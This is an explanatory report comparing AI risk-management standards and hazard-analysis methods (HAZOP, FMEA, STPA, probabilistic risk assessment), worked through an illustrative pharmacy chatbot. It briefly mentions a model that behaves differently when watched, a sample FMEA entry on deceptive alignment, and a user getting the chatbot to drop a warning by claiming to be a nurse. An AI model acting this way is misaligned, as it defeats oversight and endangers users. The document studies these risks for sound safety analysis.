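In the draft, the headings for performing the assessment, analysing the results and recording them are all on one page, while the clause on what to document runs to about a dozen pages. That clause covers the system's intended and unintended uses, its data and models, where people will use it and in which languages, who is affected, and how it could fail or be misused. About four of its pages deal with impacts, including benefits and harms, so the clause is more than form-filling. Annexes add a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an example template.

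A good form can uncover risks. If the pharmacy chain measured its error rate of 1 in 200 only on questions in English, the entry for languages should prompt someone to ask whether the chatbot does worse for customers who write in Polish or Turkish. But the form can't supply test questions in those languages, and the chain still decides for itself which uses count as sensitive.

### AI notes for a general risk standard

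ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 23894, is designed for use alongside ISO 31000. It has the same clause structure. Under each heading it refers the reader to ISO 31000, and under some it adds advice on AI.

It adds more to some ISO 31000 principles than to others. For the principle that organisations should involve the people affected, it explains how those people can help to spot problems with data, define fairness and say where a human should oversee decisions. For the principle that risk management should respond to change, it notes that some AI systems keep learning, that customers' expectations shift and that laws on AI change often. But for the principle closest to industrialised risk detection, that a structured and comprehensive approach contributes to consistent and comparable results, the entry on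 AI reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018."

Annex A of ISO/IEC 23894 lists objectives that AI may affect, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and Annex B lists sources of risk. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) gives the headings of the seven sources, which ISO/IEC 42001 repeats with short descriptions:

- a complex environment, where the system meets a wide range of situations
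- a lack of transparency and explainability
- the level of automation
- machine learning, including poor or deliberately corrupted data
- hardware faults, including errors when moving a trained model to another machine
- problems in the system's life cycle, such as design flaws or poor maintenance
- technology readiness, which covers both the unknowns of immature technology and complacency about mature technology

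These are places to look for risks, and the pharmacy would have to work out for itself what they mean for a chatbot. Customers can ask anything, so an assessor considering "a complex environment" might think of the woman on blood thinners who asks about ibuprofen, but might just as easily write a paragraph about how varied customers are.

### Govern, map, measure, manage

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions. According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unofficial summary, these functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

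Govern means building a culture of managing risk, with policies and clear responsibilities. At the pharmacy, this would include deciding who can switch the chatbot off at night. Map means establishing the context and describing the risks: who uses the chatbot, what for, and what could go wrong. Measure means analysing and assessing those risks, for example by having pharmacists mark answers. Manage means prioritising the risks and acting on them, for example by using the filter. Organisations are meant to repeat these functions and keep governing throughout.

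The framework describes outcomes and leaves open how to reach them. One outcome under Govern is that the organisation has a way to work out how much risk management it needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance". NIST matches this outcome to the clauses on risk in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and both documents leave the organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

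- access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation, which is when a model confidently states something false
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- obscene or degrading content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying on a system too much
- information integrity, which includes misinformation
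- information security
- intellectual property
- value chain and component integration, meaning risks from other companies' parts

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, reports that the profile suggests more than 200 actions for dealing with these risks. For the pharmacy, the profile's list of risks is much more useful than the seven risk sources, because "confabulation" describes the pharmacy's main hazard well. The profile does not set a maximum acceptable rate of confabulation for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

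NIST is revising the main framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). This could increase the differences between the two best-known documents, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. The revision was still unfinished in August 2026. NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for another profile, on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

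### Comparing the lists of risks

If companies choose their own methods, a shared list of risks would at least give them the same starting point. In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a post for Britain's AI Standards Hub, Leone de Castris tried to derive one from ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894, the NIST framework and China's AI safety governance framework.

The post distinguishes two approaches to risk, matching the definitions in ISO 31000 and Guide 51. It classes both ISO/IEC standards and the NIST framework as organisational. The NIST classification is debatable, because the framework defines risk by the probability and magnitude of an event's consequences, and its stated aim is to manage risks to individuals and society as well as to organisations.

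The post then merges the risks into one table, grouped by source: data, the algorithm and model, other hardware and software, and the system's interaction with its environment. For example, poor data can lead to discriminatory or inaccurate outputs, and the environment group includes damage to critical infrastructure. Leone de Castris calls the mapping tentative and incomplete. The table doesn't show which frameworks mention each risk, so readers can't use it to find the gaps in a particular framework.

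The table also shows that the field is far from having a shared vocabulary. It lists both "damage to health and safety" and "inaccurate outputs" as hazards. In Guide 51's terms, damage to health is a harm, and an inaccurate output is a hazard that can lead to it. A company that copied the table into its risk register would count one chain of events as two risks.

The international committee for AI, SC 42, describes gaps in its own standards in ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), its proposal for a new technical specification, TS 25568. The proposal points out that ISO/IEC 23894 gives no objectives or risk sources for generative AI, and too little detail on the consequences of particular risks or the factors that make them likely. It also notes that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for the risks of generative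 AI, and that no ISO standard identifies who should deal with them.

An outline that ISO circulated with the proposal suggests what the specification might contain. It has eight objectives, including accuracy, privacy and copyright, and "no catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge". Each objective would have one clause on consequences and one on likelihood, which would be more specific than anything in the published standards. In 2024 these 16 clauses filled two pages and were little more than headings. A table sorts risk sources by life-cycle stage and marks each as new, changed or the same as in older AI. One source listed under training with human feedback is a model that learns to behave differently when humans are watching.

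The outline treats testing as the same source of risk that it was in older AI, which is hard to accept. When software sorts photographs into ten categories, a computer can check its answers against a list, but the pharmacy's chatbot writes free text, so a pharmacist has to judge each answer. The outline was an early text, and the committee may well have changed this since.

The project began on 12 February 2025, according to *Information technology*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC opened the study or ballot of the committee draft on 8 May 2026, and ISO lists the specification as still under development at that stage. The specification relies on new definitions for generative AI that are also unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the draft amendment that would add them to the standard AI vocabulary, has a listed publication date of March 2027.

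The pharmacy's main hazard, the false assurance about ibuprofen, has a different place in each list:

| List | What it sorts | Where the false assurance fits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Seven sources of risk | A complex environment, or machine learning |
| NIST's generative AI profile | 12 risks | Confabulation |
| Leone de Castris | Hazards in four groups | Inaccurate outputs |
| 2024 outline of TS 25568 | Eight objectives, and risk sources by life-cycle stage | Accuracy of generated contents |

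A person can see that these entries refer to the same problem, but someone would have to write a translation between them before software could combine risk registers from hundreds of companies.

### Two chains, one chatbot

Suppose a rival pharmacy chain buys the same chatbot, without the filter, and has the same number of customers with the same needs. It also wants to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, but it takes its method from the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which the UK government published in September for public bodies. The toolkit is a reasonable choice. Its questions cover nine categories, including finance and harm to people and the environment. The chain scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiplies the two to get the risk score.

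The rival's team works through the categories and produces a different list of risks: rising costs, unclear complaints procedures, breaches of data-protection law and wrong advice about medicines. For foreseeable misuse, it records someone posing as a customer to find out what medicines that customer takes. It misses the parent asking for a child's dose, which the first chain thought of. An auditor might object to the omission, but ISO/IEC 42001 has no list of misuses to check against.

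Next, the rival scores the risk of a serious injury from wrong advice. The first chain's calculation gave 0.1 expected injuries a month without the filter, or 1.2 a year. If injuries happen independently of each other, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5% in a month, and 1 − e^(−1.2) ≈ 70% in a year.

The toolkit's likelihood table gives 2 points for a 5% to 20% chance and 4 points for a 50% to 80% chance, but doesn't specify the period these chances cover. The same risk could therefore score 2 ("unlikely") over a month and 4 ("likely") over a year.

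For impact, the toolkit offers a choice when a risk has several outcomes: weight them and combine the scores, or use the highest one. Say the rival gives a serious injury 1 for cost, because its insurer pays most of the claim, 3 for reputation and 4 for the customer's health. If it weights these at 50%, 30% and 20%, the combined impact is 2.2. The highest is 4. The risk score can then be any of these:

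| | Chance in a month (2) | Chance in a year (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted impact (2.2) | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Highest impact (4) | 8 | 16 |

The rival has decided to accept scores up to 10. It chooses the yearly chance, the stricter option, and the weighted impact. This gives a score of 8.8, so it puts the chatbot online without a filter. Only one of the four combinations would have required it to act. The first chain had rejected the same unfiltered chatbot as far too risky.

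Both chains can conform. The rival set its criteria, considered consequences for individuals, estimated a likelihood, compared the result with its criteria and had a manager accept the risk. An auditor's best objection would be that weighting a customer's health at 20% does not give a "valid" result. That would be fair, but the standard doesn't explain what makes a result valid, and another auditor might accept the weighting. The underlying difficulty is defining risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation will accept, which the toolkit's guidance calls the most challenging part of any such method.

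### Flexible methods, standard paperwork

There are good reasons for leaving companies this much freedom. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a bank with hundreds of models to a two-person firm with one chatbot. A method that suited the bank would be too much work for the small firm, and a limit on injuries would be of little use to a company that uses AI to sort invoices. NIST makes a similar case for its own framework, which it intends to be voluntary, "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic". This freedom also lets companies adopt better methods as soon as they appear. A test written into the standard in 2023 would probably have suited chatbots that answer questions, but many companies now run agents that place orders and write software.

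The paperwork has some value even at the rival chain, which might never have calculated its risk without the standard. Its file now contains a 70% yearly chance of seriously injuring a customer, the weights that made this acceptable and the name of the manager who accepted it. If a customer is injured, a court or regulator that obtains the file can see what the chain knew and who made the decision.

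Critics say these standards make the paperwork uniform but leave the analysis as varied as before. Dhiman makes a milder criticism, that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes but leaves context, contracts or the law to determine which risks are unacceptable. Dhiman also finds that popular tables matching the standard's clauses to the NIST framework and the AI Act are incomplete and sometimes misleading, because the three documents govern different things. The paper is a practitioner's conceptual comparison and doesn't measure how conforming companies behave, but the text of the standard is enough to support its claim about what the standard governs.

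The criticism matters more when conformity brings legal benefits. Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as a basis for a legal defence, as Dhiman notes, although the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A court can reasonably consider a company's process, but the example of the two pharmacy chains shows that the process may reveal little about the risk to customers.

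Companies could keep much of this freedom if they had to show how they used it. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require either chain to publish its risk criteria, the period they apply to or the weight it gives to customers' health. A customer comparing the two would see that both conform to the standard, but couldn't tell that one accepts twelve times the other's risk of serious injury.

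## Do established hazard-analysis techniques work on AI?

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can look for a risk-analysis technique in IEC 31010, a 2019 guide that describes dozens of them. Ziosi and colleagues note that the guide helps organisations choose among these techniques at each stage of risk management. Safety engineers have used some of these techniques for decades on chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

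Established hazard-analysis techniques work fairly well on an AI product, such as a chatbot together with its filter and its staff, because someone designed those parts and knows what each is for. They work much less well on the model inside the product. The published trials don't show whether two teams using the same technique would reach the same result.

This example is another chatbot that answers questions about medicines, at a smaller pharmacy chain. A model drafts each answer. A filter checks the draft and sends doubtful ones to a pharmacist, and the rest go straight to the customer. One customer asks whether she can take paracetamol tablets with a cold remedy. The remedy already contains paracetamol, so taking both for several days could damage her liver. All figures for this chatbot are illustrative.

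### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team divides the system into sections and writes down what each section should do. It then goes through a fixed list of guidewords, each suggesting a way the section could depart from that intention. For every departure that makes sense, the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any further action needed.

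For the step "the chatbot tells the customer what she can safely take", the team might write:

| Guideword | Departure from the intention | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The customer gets no answer | She guesses |
| More | The stated dose is too high | She takes an overdose |
| Less | The stated dose is too low | She stays in pain and takes something else as well |
| As well as | The answer recommends a medicine she didn't ask about | She takes something that doesn't suit her |
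| Part of | The answer covers the tablets but not the cold remedy | She takes paracetamol twice |
| Reverse | The chatbot calls an unsafe combination safe | She takes paracetamol twice |
| Other than | The answer is about a medicine with a similar name | She follows the wrong instructions |
| Late | The pharmacist replies the next morning | She has already taken both |

This is a productive quarter of an hour, and a team at another pharmacy could repeat it with the same words. But HAZOP depends on a clear intention and a short list of things that can vary. In a pipe, these are quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature, so "more" has an exact meaning. A free-text answer can vary in too many ways to list, and one that is correct in every detail can still mislead a customer by sounding too sure. For a general-purpose model, the team couldn't complete the first step, because the model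 has no single intended use. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among risk management strategies for systems built on large language models (LLMs), but its inclusion doesn't show that it works on them.

### One row of an FMEA

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the system's parts or steps and works out how each could fail. For each failure, it records the effect, the cause and the existing controls. It then rates the failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A high detection rating means the controls will probably miss the failure. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first.

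| Item | Entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Step | Draft an answer about combining medicines |
| Failure mode | The draft says paracetamol and the cold remedy are safe together |
| Effect | Liver damage |
| Cause | The model doesn't connect the remedy's brand name with paracetamol |
| Control | The filter |
| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Detection | 6 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 |

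The scale in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies FMEA to exam fairness, defines these ranks as a "serious" effect, a "very slight" probability and a "low" chance of detection.

The ranks only put failures in order. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad, so multiplying the ranks gives a number with no clear meaning. Suppose the chatbot also misspells customers' names. The team gives this a 2 for severity, a 9 for occurrence because it happens constantly, and a 9 for detection because nobody checks. The product is 2 × 9 × 9 = 162, the same as for liver damage.

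*Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance*, which also uses FMEA, notes that multiplying the ranks produces a "fictitious increase" in resolution. Three ranks from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different products, although the scale runs from 1 to 1,000. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, a July 2026 report on radiotherapy, still calculates the product but cautions that the scores are ranks assigned by experts, not measured risks. In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the product in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that puts severity first.

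*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA for machine learning with a detection rank that rises as detection becomes more likely. This reversal of the usual scale is probably a slip, but a team that followed it would give higher priority to the failures it was more likely to catch.

The main difficulty with applying FMEA to AI is that it depends on dividing a system into parts that fail in their own ways, and better scoring would not fix this. The filter and the pharmacist's queue are such parts, but the model is not. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power grid's transformers and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into components like these.

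*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a sample entry that applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI. The component is a model's alignment training, and the failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", meaning that the model has learned to appear well-behaved. The effect is that the AI takes harmful actions and causes economic or physical damage. The entry summarises the concern reasonably well, but it leaves out almost everything an analyst needs to know about how the failure mode would lead to the effect.

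### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

An analyst draws a fault tree by starting from the harm and working backwards. For the customer to damage her liver on the chatbot's advice, the draft must be dangerous, the filter must miss it, and she must follow it for long enough. The analyst joins these events with an AND gate because all three have to happen. The draft could be dangerous because the model didn't recognise the brand, misread the question or relied on an old leaflet. Any one of these causes is enough, so they go into an OR gate. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate, and the probability at an OR gate with two causes, A and B, is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

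An event tree runs forwards from one event, such as a dangerous draft, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. A bow-tie diagram combines a fault tree and an event tree around a central event, here "a dangerous answer reaches the customer". The left side shows the causes and the barriers that should stop them, such as a lookup table of brand names. The right side shows the consequences and the barriers that limit them, such as a message telling anyone who has taken too much to call a doctor. Bow-ties are popular because people with no training in probability can read them.

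All three diagrams can include only the failure paths the analyst thinks of. This is a manageable weakness for a pump, which has few ways to fail. But Wisakanto and colleagues observe that AI systems can produce failure paths that are not in the diagram. For example, a customer might get the chatbot to drop its warning by saying that she is a nurse. Wisakanto and colleagues add that retraining or a new release can change the probabilities.

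Assuming that the model and the filter fail independently is also risky. If the pharmacy's filter is built on the same model that drafts the answers, a brand name that the model doesn't recognise will probably get past both. The filter might catch 90% of the errors that testers write for it but only half of those the model makes, and the diagram wouldn't show the difference.

### Half a harm a year, or 500

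The pharmacy can put numbers on the event tree. Suppose the chatbot gets 1,000,000 questions a year and drafts a dangerously wrong answer to 1 in 10,000. The filter and the pharmacist fail to catch 10% of these, and 5% of the uncaught answers cause harm:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 10% × 5% = 0.5 harms a year.

Each of the three rates is a guess, and incident data can't supply them. Suppose each could be ten times too high or ten times too low:

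| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerously wrong | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Not caught | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Uncaught answers that cause harm | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Harms a year | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 500 |

The result runs from one harm in 2,000 years to more than one a day, but it reaches those extremes only if all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If each tenfold range has a 90% chance of containing the true rate and the errors are unrelated, the 90% range for the result is roughly 0.01 to 25 harms a year. That is still too wide to tell whether the chatbot meets a limit of, say, one harm in ten years.

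Tenfold uncertainty is realistic. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* cites a study in which clinicians saw a potential for severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments of GPT-4's answers to simulated messages from cancer patients. That is about 7%, or 700 times the rate assumed here. GPT-4 is an old model and those patients were seriously ill, so the true rate for the pharmacy is probably much lower, but the study gives little indication of how much lower. Medical researchers also study failures less often than one might expect. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of research on summarising clinical texts with LLMs, found that only six studies, or 20%, analysed how the models failed.

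The rates at which the filter and the pharmacist miss dangerous answers are much easier to measure than the model's error rate. If the pharmacy collects 1,000 dangerous answers from its own model and runs them through both checks, it can measure the share they miss to within about two percentage points. This alone narrows the extreme range to roughly 0.005 to 50. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the pharmacy would need to mark about 30,000 answers and find no dangerous ones, which would take roughly 1,000 hours.

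### STPA

In the early 2000s, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued that accidents in complex systems often happen although no part has broken. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson later developed with John Thomas, therefore treats safety as a matter of control. It has four steps:

1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the pharmacy, one loss is an injured customer, and one hazard is that a customer acts on unsafe advice.
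2. The analyst draws who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. The chain's managers set rules for the pharmacists and the chatbot supplier, the supplier sets the filter's threshold, and the filter decides which drafts go to a pharmacist.
3. For each control action, the analyst considers how it could be unsafe: if it doesn't happen, if it happens when it shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. Here, the filter might pass a question to the pharmacist only after the customer has seen the draft answer.
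4. The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about and writes a requirement to prevent it.

In one such scenario, the pharmacists complain that they get too many questions, so the supplier raises the filter's threshold and it passes on fewer. Nobody tells the pharmacists, who still believe they see every risky question. The model, the filter and the pharmacists are all working as intended, so an FMEA of the separate parts could easily miss the problem. The new requirement might be that nobody changes the threshold without a pharmacist's approval.

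STPA suits AI better than FMEA because the analyst doesn't have to break the model into parts. But the analyst does have to map who controls whom, and with AI that can change. If the pharmacy chain tells its pharmacists to approve the chatbot's drafts unless they can prove them wrong, the chatbot is in effect controlling the pharmacists. STPA also doesn't estimate likelihood, so the chain would get a useful list of requirements but couldn't tell from it whether the chatbot would stay within a limit of one harm in ten years.

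### Trials on AI systems

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried FMEA and STPA on software that turns text into images. They interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such software and held workshops with 15 artists who use it. They then applied each technique, unaltered, to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and an artist's use of the finished product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses.

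For the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. One, new as far as the researchers knew, was that a filter meant to remove foreign languages could also remove new English words. Many of these words come from marginalised groups, so the model would serve artists from those groups less well. STPA also revealed this problem, and some of the 22 unsafe control actions it identified were between teams. For example, the responsible-AI team could send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

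This shows that the techniques can find real problems in a day or two per analysis, without access to the model's internals. The researchers call their work a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They also had no independent list of the software's hazards, so they couldn't tell how many they had missed.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) later tested STPA on three very different systems: a simple statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses without a human in the loop, and text-to-image software for storyboards. Ordinary STPA needed little change for finding unsafe control actions but more for defining losses, because people disagree about harms such as a loss of creativity in a way that they don't about a plane crash.

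Drawing the controls was also harder. The sepsis warning is meant to advise doctors, but it becomes a controller if a hospital requires them to follow it. The researchers also added a kind of scenario they consider unique to AI, in which retraining or wider use gives a system abilities its safeguards were not designed for. They published their adaptations as a guideline called PHASE. Analysts can't anticipate every new ability, but they can at least require someone to repeat the analysis after each update.

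LLMs are also starting to do hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an LLM-based hazard-analysis tool and finds hazards in the software around the model, including unlogged calls to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. These tools appeal largely because expert analysis is expensive. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) describe FMEA as time-consuming and heavily dependent on experts' experience. They had four LLMs suggest failure modes for a radiotherapy planning tool.

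That dependence on experience is a problem for industrialised risk detection. One person led the analysis in both of Rismani's studies, so they can't show whether a second analyst would have found the same hazards. A better test comes from medicine, where Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*) had two hospital teams each carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. They then checked the findings against direct observation, the opinions of other staff and the hospital's incident reports. Researchers could run a similar test on AI by having two teams analyse the same chatbot.

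### Adapting nuclear methods to a whole model

Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees, event trees and estimates of uncertainty into a numerical estimate of a whole system's risk. Engineers used it in the Apollo programme and later for nuclear power stations. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it for general-purpose AI. They can't divide the model into components, so they divide the analysis into the AI's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world, and the areas of life it could affect.

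An assessor takes these aspects one at a time, imagines each at the highest level plausible for the system while holding the others fixed, and considers what harm becomes possible. The assessor has to consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. The pharmacy's chatbot could hurt someone by getting a dose wrong, but also by accurately answering a person who wants to poison a relative. Assessors can easily leave the second case out of an FMEA because no part has failed.

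The assessor then describes each path to harm step by step and estimates the probability of each step given the one before. One simplified version is

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do).

Severity has six levels and likelihood has nine bands, which run from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds longer than one to a trillion. A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasons and may revise their estimates. The final figure is the highest estimate remaining after this discussion. The headline result is the highest risk level for any path, so a long list of minor risks doesn't lower it.

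The bands are wide so that assessors don't have to give an exact probability, but they may still be too narrow. With 0.5 expected harms a year, the pharmacy has about a 39% chance of at least one, which falls in the top band. With 0.0005, the odds are about 1:2,000, which is outside that band. Two careful assessors could therefore choose different bands because they started from different guesses.

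Experts from established risk fields reviewed the method and liked its structure, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. The tool is a spreadsheet, which the 2025 paper describes as an alpha version in initial user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that its results may not be perfectly reproducible and that estimates for events that have never happened are hard to validate.

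### Asking experts about cyberattacks

The most detailed numerical attempt concerns the use of AI in cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They took the method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model calculates the expected damage in dollars:

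annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

The probability that an attack succeeds depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving around in it, all of which must succeed. Murray and colleagues first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate every number for a world without useful AI. They then asked experts how the numbers change as AI improves, because no data link a model's test score to the number of ransomware attacks.

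Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor, they saw five increasingly difficult hacking tasks, all from one of two benchmarks, and estimated what the factor would be if criminals had an AI able to do each task. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They also wrote down their reasons. They then discussed their differences in an online workshop run by skilled forecasters, and each gave a second, final set of estimates in private. This is a version of the Delphi method, which aims to let experts learn from one another without the most senior person deciding the outcome.

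A computer turned each expert's answers into probability distributions and sampled them at random many times, using one expert's views at a time. The resulting range of possible damage reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among them.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should arguably give a wider range, but the correlation between the guess's distance from the others and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing it.

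A full set of estimates takes weeks or months, so for the other eight models Murray and colleagues had an LLM play five experts. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two groups, the LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the LLM's. The eight models that rely on the LLM alone may therefore understate the risk.

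In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Surprisingly, it was lower in the other two. This is partly because the LLM estimated that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. It is also partly an artefact, because the baseline included a small chance of very large losses and the LLM often gave a narrower range that left them out, which lowered the average. AI has improved a great deal since then, and even at the time Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact figures for decisions.

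### Are the numbers false precision?

Critics can fairly say that the product of four guesses is still a guess, and that writing it as "0.5 harms a year" makes it look like a measurement. Managers will remember the 0.5 and forget the range. A company could also adjust one uncertain rate until the result falls below its limit, and an outsider would struggle to prove that rate wrong. Experience with risk priority numbers supports this worry, since teams kept ranking failures by scores such as 162 and 180 long after statisticians had explained the problem.

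Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Suppose two of the pharmacy's managers both accept a limit of 0.1 harms a year, but one calls the chatbot's risk low and the other calls it high. When they write out the chain, they find that they disagree only about what share of dangerous answers goes uncaught. One thinks it is 1%, which gives 0.05 harms a year, and the other thinks it is 50%, which gives 2.5. They can settle that with the test of 1,000 answers.

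The flaw in the cyber-risk models also supports the reply. Readers can see that two results fell partly because of how the LLM drew its ranges, and can correct for it. If the report had rated the risk of espionage as "moderate", nobody could have found the mistake. Decisions made without numbers still involve guesses. A company that puts a chatbot online has already judged that the risk is low enough, and most developers of the largest models make a similar judgement when they set capability thresholds without estimating the harm.

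The reply is convincing about using numbers within an analysis to identify which rate to measure next, but less convincing about using them as a pass mark. With a range of 0.01 to 25 and a limit of 0.1, the pharmacy can't say whether its chatbot passes or fails. Murray and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power refined their methods over decades, partly by learning from failures. Pharmacies could do the same with the medication chatbot if they had a reliable record of its failures.

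## Which industries already have common rules for analysing AI risk?

Makers of road vehicles, medical devices and industrial machinery have the most developed rules. Each industry already had common methods of risk analysis before machine learning arrived, and its committees are extending them to AI. The rules set out what engineers should look for and in what order, but mostly leave manufacturers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Driverless cars also have a reliable record of how much people use them and how often someone gets hurt, which the pharmacy chatbot lacks.

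### A missed pedestrian

Suppose a driverless car fails to detect a man crossing the road at dusk. Engineers can use four documents to analyse this hazard, and the most relevant one depends on why the car missed him.

ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. For example, a loose connector might freeze the camera's picture, so that the car steers by an image of an empty road. Engineers grade the hazard on three scales:

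- severity, from 0 to 3: how badly someone could be hurt
- exposure, from 0 to 4: how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter
- controllability, from 0 to 3: how hard it would be for the driver or anyone else to avoid the harm

The frozen picture gets the top grade on all three scales, because the collision could kill, the car meets pedestrians on most trips and nobody is at the wheel. A table converts the grades into an "automotive safety integrity level" from A to D. Three top grades give D, the strictest level, and lowering any one by a step gives C. The level determines how rigorously the maker has to design and test the system. For random hardware faults at level D, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. Two teams may still disagree about a grade, but they use the same scales and table, which the two pharmacy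 chains did not get from ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm that a car causes without malfunctioning. Suppose the camera and computer work as designed, but a pedestrian is carrying a wardrobe door that hides most of his body, and the software doesn't classify him as a person. Engineers call such circumstances a triggering condition. If they know of a hazardous scenario, they can change the design or restrict where the car drives. They also have to search for unknown scenarios in simulation, on test tracks and on roads, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This search is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that the car misses a pedestrian less than once in 10 million miles, they would have to drive it about 30 million miles without a miss and, strictly speaking, start again after each software update.

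ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers the AI components inside the vehicle. A draft of the specification has clauses on deriving safety requirements, setting metrics and thresholds, choosing an architecture and managing data. The choice of metric matters in the case of the missed pedestrian. A man behind a wardrobe door looks much the same in six successive images, so the model will probably miss him in all of them. If its errors were independent, a model that misses 10% of pedestrians in any single image would miss the same person six times in a row only one time in a million. The team therefore has to measure runs of misses as well as the miss rate for single images. It could also add images of people carrying large objects to the training data, or install a laser sensor that detects obstacles without having to classify them.

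The specification does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026, only 14 months after publishing it.

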